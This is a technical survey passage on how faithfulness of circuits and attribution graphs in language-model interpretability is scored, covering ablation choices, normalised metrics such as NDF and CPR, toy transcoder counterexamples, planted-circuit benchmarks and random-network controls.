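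Miller and colleagues show the effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a compiler generated its weights from a program. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. An earlier paper had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer while testing three search algorithms based on resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, and had all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

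Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the removed part was.

To minimise spoofing, this method replaces each part with the constant that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage is at least that of the best constant in the mixture. Any extra damage from another such replacement must therefore be spoofing.

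The extra damage is large for most replacements. For the median attention head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling from a random prompt and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much damage as resampling from a corrupted prompt that differs only in its names, so a well-matched corrupted prompt avoids most of the spoofing for single components.

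The gap is wider for whole circuits. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits with optimised constants did 32% less damage than the best ones with matched corrupted prompts, and 88% less than the best ones with random resampling. The replacement value also affects whether the circuit people worked out by hand looks good. With optimised constants, a search for circuits of the same size improved on it by only 29%, while with the other replacement values, the search found smaller circuits that did 84–85% less damage.

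Li and Janson take this as support for optimised constants, since careful manual work probably did find the important parts. That is reasonable, but the constants also help a circuit a lot. Although they contain nothing about the particular prompt, they can contain information about the task, such as that a name comes next, and they are fitted to make the circuit's output match the full model's. A circuit that scores well with optimised constants handles what varies between the prompts, but may not be able to do the task from scratch.

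### Connections, positions and outputs

Removing a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it. Removing an edge changes only what one of those components receives. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it was proposed, so a test should ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, and distinguish between token positions if the circuit specifies them. The researchers who found the circuit for indirect object identification instead described it in terms of edges and tested it by ablating nodes.

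There is less agreement about how to compare the outputs. Many studies use the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. This measure detects effects too small to change the model's answer, and it is unaffected by changes unrelated to the choice between the two. But it leaves out every other token. If the full model and the circuit both score "Mary" 3 logits above "John", the circuit is rated a perfect match even if its most likely next word is "them".

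The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the circuit's and the full model's probability distributions over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when they are identical and grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the full model favours. It would detect the "them" error, but it also increases with changes that don't affect the task. Counting correct answers is easier to interpret than either measure, but it doesn't detect changes that leave the answer the same.

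### How far published scores moved

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of these choices. They then rescored three published circuits in different ways.

The discoverers of the indirect object identification circuit had reported that it recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had ablated nodes at specific token positions and replaced their activations with means. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. The median was well over 100% with edges and specified positions, the combination that best matches the circuit as they had described it. Resampling gave lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%, which would have made the circuit much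 less convincing.

The score also depended on whether they averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3, or 100%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (200% + 80%)/2, or 140%. The discoverers used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores on their data. The circuit also scored better when the sentence mentioned the two people in one order than in the other, and the 87% figure doesn't show this effect of wording.

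The third circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays, shows that even the score of an empty circuit depends on the replacement value. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with means, it was right about a third of the time, which matches guessing among the three possible sports. When they used values from a corrupted prompt, it was never right, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% with corrupted-prompt values and far better with means. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and weren't looking for a complete circuit.

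These results are from 2024 and come from small models, but anyone scoring a subgraph faces the same choices. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without a description of how it was calculated, and percentages from two papers are rarely comparable.

### The worst prompts

An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the indirect object identification circuit varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such failures in three published circuits. For each circuit, it combined 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts into a million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on each pair.

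| Task | Mean, any corrupted prompt | Worst pair | Mean, matched corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Naming a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The matched prompts are closer to the ones the discoverers used. For indirect object identification, for example, they keep the same place and object and change only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by arguing that the published explanation of this circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. That's a fair challenge to the explanation, but spoofing probably inflates the higher figure as a measure of what the circuit lacks. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation, the same corrupted prompt supplied the replacement values, and the circuit tended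 to answer with "file", a word from that prompt.

Matching doesn't remove the problem. The worst matched pair for indirect object identification was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the circuit gave a wrong name with high confidence on ordinary-looking prompts.

"Kiss" and "necklace" often appear among the worst cases, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. In the published list of the ten worst pairs, six involve one of these objects and the other four involve a basketball. The names may matter as much as the objects. In all ten pairs, the correct answer is a name usually given to women, and the corrupted prompt contains only names usually given to men. If parts of the model outside the circuit use a name's gender, the replacement values would contradict what the circuit computes.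 Under either explanation, the circuit leaves out something that depends on the words in the prompt.

The circuit for later years held up much better. Its worst cases were predictable, such as a clean prompt with a year ending in 94, which allows few answers, paired with a corrupted prompt with a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. Even in those cases, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's.

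A worst-case test can be run with few prompts. If 59 prompts are drawn at random, there is a 95% chance that the worst result among them is at least as bad as 95% of all possible results, because the chance that all 59 miss the worst twentieth is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent draws are enough for a similar bound on the worst 1%.

### Putting the score on a common scale

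A logit difference of 2 may be nearly all of the full model's on one task and a small part of it on another. Most studies therefore rescale. Mueller and colleagues define

f = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where each term is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0. If the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt, the empty circuit is simply the full model run on that prompt, which is how Wu and Barez compute it.

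f can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a circuit that scores too low on one prompt and too high on another can still get a good average. Suppose the full model scores 3.0 and the empty circuit 0.2 on each of two prompts. A circuit that scores 1.2 on one prompt and 4.8 on the other gets f = 0.36 and f = 1.64. The average is a perfect 1.0, although f is off by 0.64 on both prompts.

The other error comes from a small denominator. If the full model scores 0.5 and the empty circuit 0.4, a circuit that scores 0.9 gets f = 5.0. The corrupted prompt barely changed the score, so dividing by that change turns an ordinary deviation into a very large f, and one such prompt can dominate an average.

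Wu and Barez met both problems when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They propose a score based on the size of the deviation, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|full − circuit| / |full − empty|, 1).

It treats overshooting and undershooting alike and always lies between 0 and 1. The table applies both scores to the invented cases above and to three multiple-choice marketing questions that Wu and Barez asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The scores for those three questions come from unrounded values, so recalculating them from the table gives slightly different results.

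| Case | Full | Empty | Circuit | f | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, undershoots | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Invented, overshoots | 3.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| Invented, small gap | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Marketing question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Marketing question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Marketing question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

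The strangest result is for question 2, where the model did better with the question removed than with it in place, so the denominator is negative. The circuit did worse than the model did in either case and still scored above 1. Its NDF is 0.68, which is at least a sensible measure of how close the circuit came to the full model.

Some evidence suggests that NDF tracks something useful. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts that elicit gender bias from GPT-2 small and compared the best and worst of ten circuits for each prompt. When they switched off the gender-related features they found in each circuit, bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The difference per feature was just as clear.

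NDF still depends on the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. If the full model scores 0.5 and the empty circuit scores 0.4, a circuit that scores 0.62 gets an NDF of 0, and so does one that scores 5. On a prompt where corruption makes little difference, a low NDF may therefore reflect a poor choice of corrupted prompt. A useless circuit can also average above 0, since random circuits reach 0.1 to 0.2 on some benchmarks. It is safest to publish the raw scores of the full model, the empty circuit and the tested circuit alongside the NDF, and to exclude prompts where the gap is too small to measure anything. The threshold for excluding them has to be set before seeing the results.

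KL divergence can go on a similar scale. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, which trains an AI agent to search for circuits, uses

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL is the divergence between the circuit and the full model, and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. Because KL can't be negative, no circuit can score above 1, so overshooting on one prompt can't make up for undershooting on another. The score can still fall below 0, and the denominator still matters. With a KL of 0.4, a circuit scores 0.9 if KL_cut is 4 but only 0.2 if KL_cut is 0.5.

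Even a well-behaved score may have a maximum below 1. Khadka's agent starts from the 3,000 most promising of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, so its circuit can't score higher than those 3,000 edges together. On prompts such as "The capital of France is", the 3,000 edges score 0.92 and the agent's circuit of 650 edges scores 0.89, close to that maximum.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

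A larger circuit usually gets a higher score, so comparing two search methods at a single size can be misleading. In the MIB benchmark, each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's parts to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot f against size and compute two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

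CPR is meant to favour methods that find the parts that help the model with the task, while CMD is meant to favour those that find every part with a strong effect, including parts that make the model worse at the task. CMD is closer to measuring whether a subgraph faithfully describes what the model computes.

The latest results show how much these purposes can differ. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each part of the model. At every training step, they pick a random circuit size, replace most of the activity of the lower-ranked parts with values from a counterfactual prompt, and adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. In September 2026, their method ranked first on the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

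A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer over the alternative several times more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because the method leaves out parts that suppress the correct answer. This is an impressive result for finding parts that promote an answer, but a circuit without the suppressing parts is not faithful to the model's computation, which includes them.

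Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high scores at some circuit sizes can make up for low scores at others, and because large circuits dominate it. Half of the horizontal axis covers circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model, where even a bad method's score must rise to 1 because the circuit eventually includes everything. A random ordering gets about 0.25 from that half alone, while all the circuits smaller than a tenth of the model occupy a tenth of the axis.

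Their alternative, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. This share is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count. By this measure their method's lead largely disappears. It is ahead of an older method, integrated gradients, for some kinds of part and slightly behind for others. Compactness can't exceed 1, but it only measures which of the two answers the circuit prefers, so a circuit can get a perfect score while exaggerating the model's preference fivefold.

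CMD doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it averages over prompts before taking the absolute deviation from 1. The invented circuit that scored 0.36 and 1.64 would still count as perfect. NDF takes the deviation on each prompt before averaging, so it is the better choice for testing whether a circuit describes the model on particular prompts.

For circuits made of sparse features, a researcher also has to decide how to treat the reconstruction errors. Keeping them all lets unexplained activity improve the circuit's score, and removing them all penalises the circuit for the dictionary's failures. Arora and colleagues score each error like any other part, so an error that matters counts towards the circuit's size. This seems the fairest option for scoring a pruned attribution graph too, because a reader can then see how much of the result depends on parts that nobody can interpret.

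### Deleting words instead of components

The same issues come up in a simpler test, which removes words from the prompt and leaves the model intact. An attribution method ranks the input tokens by importance. The tester deletes them one at a time, most important first, and records how far the model's output falls. The average fall over all the steps is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

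AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [output on the full input − output with the top i tokens deleted],

where N is the number of tokens. A high value is supposed to mean that the ranking is faithful.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows with two toy models that the score also depends on how the model works. Each model adds up four inputs, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The weights are the exact importance of each input, so a ranking based on them is perfectly faithful. As inputs are removed in that order, the first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90, because it relies mostly on one input.

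To fix this, they find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering could achieve for that model and input, then rescale the score so that these become 0 and 1. Both toy rankings then get 1. Trying every ordering is feasible only for up to about a dozen tokens, so they use an approximate search for longer texts.

The highest achievable AOPC on the same reviews averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first but rather poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare such scores across models without normalising them.

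Normalisation mostly changes the ranking of models and leaves the ranking of attribution methods within a model almost intact. On one set of news articles, the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods, where 1 means the same order. Within a model, the limits on a given input are the same for every method, so rescaling can't change the methods' order on that input. It can change their overall order only by changing how much each input counts in the average.

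The limits on AOPC also vary from input to input, so raw scores for two wordings of a prompt can't be compared directly, just as scores for two models can't. Suppose someone adds six words to the first toy model's input and the model ignores them. The faithful ranking places these words last, after the output has already fallen by 1.0, so the average fall rises from 0.75 to 0.90. AOPC has gone up because the text is longer, although the ranking is no more faithful. After normalisation, both inputs get a score of 1.

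Some work on this kind of attribution also uses the term "attribution graph". In CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), for example, the graph links tokens of the prompt and the generated text, and has no nodes for features. Deleting tokens can test whether such a graph identifies the words that influenced an answer, but not whether a claim about the steps inside the model is correct. Deleting "Dallas" can't show whether the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through Texas or by a shortcut, because it would remove both routes.

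## Checking the metric on known mechanisms and random controls

A score for a graph or circuit is useful only if it ranks right explanations above wrong ones. Nobody knows the right explanation for a large language model, so researchers check their metrics on small networks whose mechanism they know, or on random networks and random components, where a good metric should find nothing.

### Wrong mechanisms with perfect reconstruction

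*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) starts with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input. Two neurons per input are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these features.

Olah then changes the transcoder's training data and leaves the layer alone. One data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), now makes up a fixed share of the inputs, 5% in one demonstration. The transcoder learns a new feature that is active on p and outputs p:

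y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

The layer does nothing special with p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model has not. The sparsity penalty encourages this because memorising p takes one feature, while the correct solution needs three. In Olah's scans, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the penalty's strength and p's share of the training data.

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and no other feature is active near p. On p, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 and the transcoder outputs (1, 1, 1). This matches the layer's output exactly, so the reconstruction score for p would be perfect. If the first input drops to 0.5, the layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An attribution graph for p would trace each output equally to all three inputs, although each of the layer's outputs depends on only one.

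The mistake does appear in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three inputs in this example, the layer's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, while the transcoder's is all ones. Olah therefore adds a training penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating them in full would take too much compute, so the penalty compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. With this penalty the memorised feature disappeared, though the features for the three inputs stayed slightly off their correct directions.

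A transcoder could still game the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active, and so add little to the training loss. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If ten neurons together represent one feature, they also respond to other things, and a transcoder that matched all these small responses would be modelling a by-product of superposition. Olah presents the whole note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. But the counterexample doesn't depend on how well the penalty works, because it only has to show that a transcoder can reconstruct outputs well while using the wrong mechanism.

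It also matters for comparisons between wordings, because stock phrases recur often in training text. If a transcoder memorises one, the graph for that phrase will contain a feature that the graph for a paraphrase lacks, even if the model processes both the same way. The toy model can't show how common this is in practice.

### Several steps collapsed into one

A transcoder has to match the model's true activity after every layer, which Olah notes limits how far its mechanism can stray. Cross-layer transcoders can partly escape this limit, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.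 Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). With inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1 and f and h are 0, so i is 1.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the values for both layers directly. A per-layer transcoder also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

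Both explanations have perfect output and reconstruction scores on every input, so those scores can't distinguish them. The coverage scores wouldn't distinguish them either, because with no reconstruction error both graphs would have replacement and completeness scores of 1.

Setting e to 0 distinguishes the network from the lookup table. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), this makes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 in the network, but under the lookup table i would stay at 1 because it is computed directly from the inputs. Suppressing one of the transcoder's own features would be much less informative. Removing the feature for this input combination lowers e and g, which lowers i through the network's real second step, so i drops as the wrong graph implies it should. A test of a cross-layer graph therefore has to include interventions on intermediate activity that the graph leaves out.

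The lookup table also exaggerates differences between inputs. The network uses the same second-layer neuron for (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which both make the expression true. The transcoder uses a separate feature for each, so the graphs for these two inputs would not share a final step, even though the model's computations do.

The training objective causes this. It penalises active features, but once a feature is active, writing to further layers adds little to the penalty. Some versions also penalise the size of what a feature writes, but they usually measure its outputs to all layers as one long vector. The penalty for one feature writing equally to four layers is then √4 = 2 times the penalty for writing to one, while four separate features would make it four times as large.

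The evidence from language models is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two types also produced different graphs for how Gemma-2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph ran mostly from features in the first two layers and looked like pure memorisation. In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features for "sell" and related words.

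Steering the present-tense features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the model has a general verb mechanism that the cross-layer graph missed. It doesn't show how much the model relies on that mechanism for the real licence, where the researchers concede that the cross-layer account could be correct.

In the online discussion of this work, one reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder gives the wrong output, such as values other than +1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers welcomed the test but replied that faithfulness requires more, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The two positions are closer than they sound, because setting e to 0 while leaving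 a and b unchanged puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, and the two explanations make different predictions about that state.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this Boolean function and asked whether the exact circuit matters. The researcher replied that the network uses two steps, so a one-step account misses what the graph is supposed to show. That seems right if the goal is to learn how a model reached its answer. The same reader thought the licence case showed only that one transcoder had missed one middle-layer feature. The researcher answered that this is the problem, because the training objective encourages transcoders to miss such features.

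The proposed remedy is to apply a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to. One commenter had tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. There is no fix yet, though the cause may be well understood.

### Planted circuits

Hand-built counterexamples show that a metric can fail, but they can't be used to rank methods across many cases. For that purpose, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) now provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from short programs, and the other is a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

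Miller and colleagues tested a compiled transformer, which is unlike a trained network because most of its weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to follow the programs. During training, they replaced the value of one step in the program with its value on a second input, did the same to the matching component of the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. This ties the matching components to the program but doesn't stop other components from influencing the answer, so they also replaced the values of those other components and penalised the transformer if its output was no longer correct.

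In a comparison of circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models, ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep. Earlier work had left unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, performed poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path between two inputs was a strong competitor to ACDC.

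If a method can't find these planted circuits, there is good reason to doubt it, but finding them is weaker evidence that it works on large models. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Training also keeps the circuit separate from the rest of the network, whereas a large model may have several overlapping routes to an answer, like the two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". Components outside a planted circuit can still contribute constant values, so zero ablation may make them look important. The planted circuits also consist of attention heads and MLP layers, so they can't show whether a transcoder has found the right features.

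### Editing a model to create wrong explanations

A large model's full mechanism is unknown, but researchers can change one fact the model relies on and infer which of two explanations is now wrong. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use this idea in their Causal Diagnosticity framework, described in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. The framework tests faithfulness metrics for written explanations, such as chains of thought, not for circuits.

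One way to test a faithfulness metric is to edit a model in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. One version is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful to the first version but not the second. The metric's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

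The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, followed by Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens: replace the explanation with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering: cut the explanation short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
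| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP: compare the inputs behind answer and explanation | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability: see whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Filler tokens is the only metric that scored above chance on every task with both models, and even its score for multi-step questions is modest. Simulatability did not distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones at all. The table omits a fourth task, on analogies, because the edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, and for analogies it did so less than half the time. They call the analogy results unreliable.

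How a metric records the effect matters as much as how it changes the explanation. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler tokens metric scored 0.83 when it measured how far the answer's score fell, but exactly 0.50 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

The main experiments add sentences to the prompt without changing the model's weights. This is a weakness for questions of wording, because a metric could do well by detecting that an explanation repeats something in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also ran Qwen with edits to its weights. The metrics' scores differed significantly from those with prompt edits only on fact-checking, where the weight edits were much less effective. This is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

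The design would also work for attribution graphs. Someone could edit a model's weights in two ways that lead to the same answer, then trace both versions on the same prompt to rule out differences in wording. They could then check whether a metric scores each version's own graph better than the other's.

### Randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar results. Its example uses an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. When this model processed 300 film reviews, some directions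 in its activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. A simple classifier trained on the activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, but the classifier's success is probably genuine. Random weights scramble information about the words in a review without destroying it, so a classifier can still learn which patterns go with praise. Its success does not show that the network computes sentiment.

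Adebayo and colleagues made randomised weights a standard control in 2018. They found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, still looked plausible after they randomised the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still list failures of such checks among the common problems of attribution methods. Later research found the same problem in tools used to find circuits. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse dictionaries find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and circuit searches can return explanations of random networks.

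Instead of randomising the whole network, a researcher can reinitialise a single block, rotate the activity at one layer at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic test, because if the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The control takes more compute for attribution graphs, because a transcoder trained on the original model would reconstruct a randomised one badly. The resulting graph would be full of error nodes and would score lower because of the poor reconstruction, so a fair test needs a new transcoder for every random version.

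Passing this check shows that the result depends on something the model learned. *The Dead Salmons* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well. In studies of small networks, many conflicting circuits remained even after researchers selected for faithfulness and small size. In the Dallas example, one circuit might contain only the route through Texas and another only the shortcut, and each might be enough to produce "Austin". Both could score higher than every random network. More targeted interventions may distinguish between them, and if they don't, the researcher should report both.

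### Random words and random subgraphs

Another control leaves the model intact and randomises the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) apply it in *ICE* to methods that rank a prompt's words by importance. They keep the top fifth of the tokens, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction remains. This retention score uses the same scale as f for circuits, with 0 for an empty input and 1 for the full one.

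They then measure retention for 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. With 0.50 for an empty input, retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. Even then, their formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10, for this one sentence, so evidence of this kind has to build up over many inputs.

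Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets, using one attention-based and one gradient-based method of ranking tokens. When they deleted the other tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%. They call these explanations "anti-faithful" because random words would have done better. The gradient-based method produced 14 of the 18.

The control shows that many of these rankings were no better than random ones, which a raw retention score would not have revealed. Most of the results do not justify the phrase "worse than chance", however. Only two of the 18 were below 40%, and several were within a point or two of 50%. The published procedure also counts ties as losses. If an explanation picks one word out of eight, a random draw picks the same word an eighth of the time, so even a meaningless explanation would win only about 44% of comparisons.

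The result also depends on how the experimenter removes the other words. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from unrelated examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rate was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. A random control corrects for some, but evidently not all, of the damage from unnatural input, because that damage affects the random sets too.

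The same procedure works for circuits. A researcher draws random subgraphs with as many edges as the circuit, preferably with the same number in each layer, and scores them with the same replacement values. If the circuit beats all of 50 random subgraphs, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. This supports the claim that the chosen edges matter more than arbitrary ones, but not that the circuit is complete or that each edge does what its label suggests. The test can also be very easy to pass, since a small random subgraph may not even connect the prompt to the output. Comparing the circuit with components chosen by a simple rule is a harder test, as the stop-sign experiment showed.

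### Random groups of features

Birardi and Paulo used random and rule-based controls to test their automatic labels for groups of features. In each trial they tried to replace one answer with another, such as one state's capital with another's. They suppressed the features labelled with the original city, state and capital, and amplified those labelled with the new ones. The random control changed the same number of features in each layer, all from outside the labelled groups.

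| Type of question | Original answer gone, labelled / random | New answer produced, labelled / random |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% / 83.4% | 72.8% / 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% / 88.1% | 77.8% / 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% / 87.4% | 41.7% / 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 37.8% / 74.4% | 18.9% / 1.1% |

The figures for removing the original answer use the default settings, while those for producing the new answer use the best settings found for each pair. That search covered more combinations for the labelled groups, seven against three, but this can't explain gaps as large as those for capitals and authors.

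In three of the four domains, random groups removed the original answer more often than labelled groups did. Many published interventions count as successful when the researcher suppresses some features and the answer disappears. Birardi and Paulo explain the result by saying that suppression needs only to cover enough of the original answer's circuit, whatever the features mean, but this doesn't fit the control very well because the random groups excluded the labelled features. Each trial also amplified unrelated features, by a factor of 20 by default, which could easily displace the original answer. The control therefore can't show how often suppressing random features would be enough by itself, but it does show that an answer's disappearance is poor evidence for a label when the intervention is this strong.

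Producing the right new answer is much better evidence, because random disruption almost never does it. Birardi and Paulo also ran stricter controls with Austin as the new answer and the other 49 states as starting points. Their automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and a human annotator's groups for 38. When they shuffled the labels on the human annotator's groups, none succeeded. The 100 features with the most influence in the graph succeeded for 6 states, even though their total influence was about twice that of the features in an average automatic trial.

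In an earlier version of the influence control, the top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states, because the software gave them the automatic labels and tried different combinations of labelled groups. Without these steps, the rates were 6%, 12% and 2%. A control can fail by containing some of the information it is supposed to lack, which here made the automatic method at first seem to add almost nothing.

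Passing these controls shows that the labelled features carry information about particular answers, and that the effect isn't due to their number, layers or influence. It doesn't show that the edges between the groups are correct. The labels come from how features respond to test prompts, and a group labelled "Texas" could steer the model towards Austin even if the graph were wrong about what activates that group or how its effect reaches the output. Birardi and Paulo likewise don't claim to have identified the full mechanism.

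## Measuring how far two graphs differ

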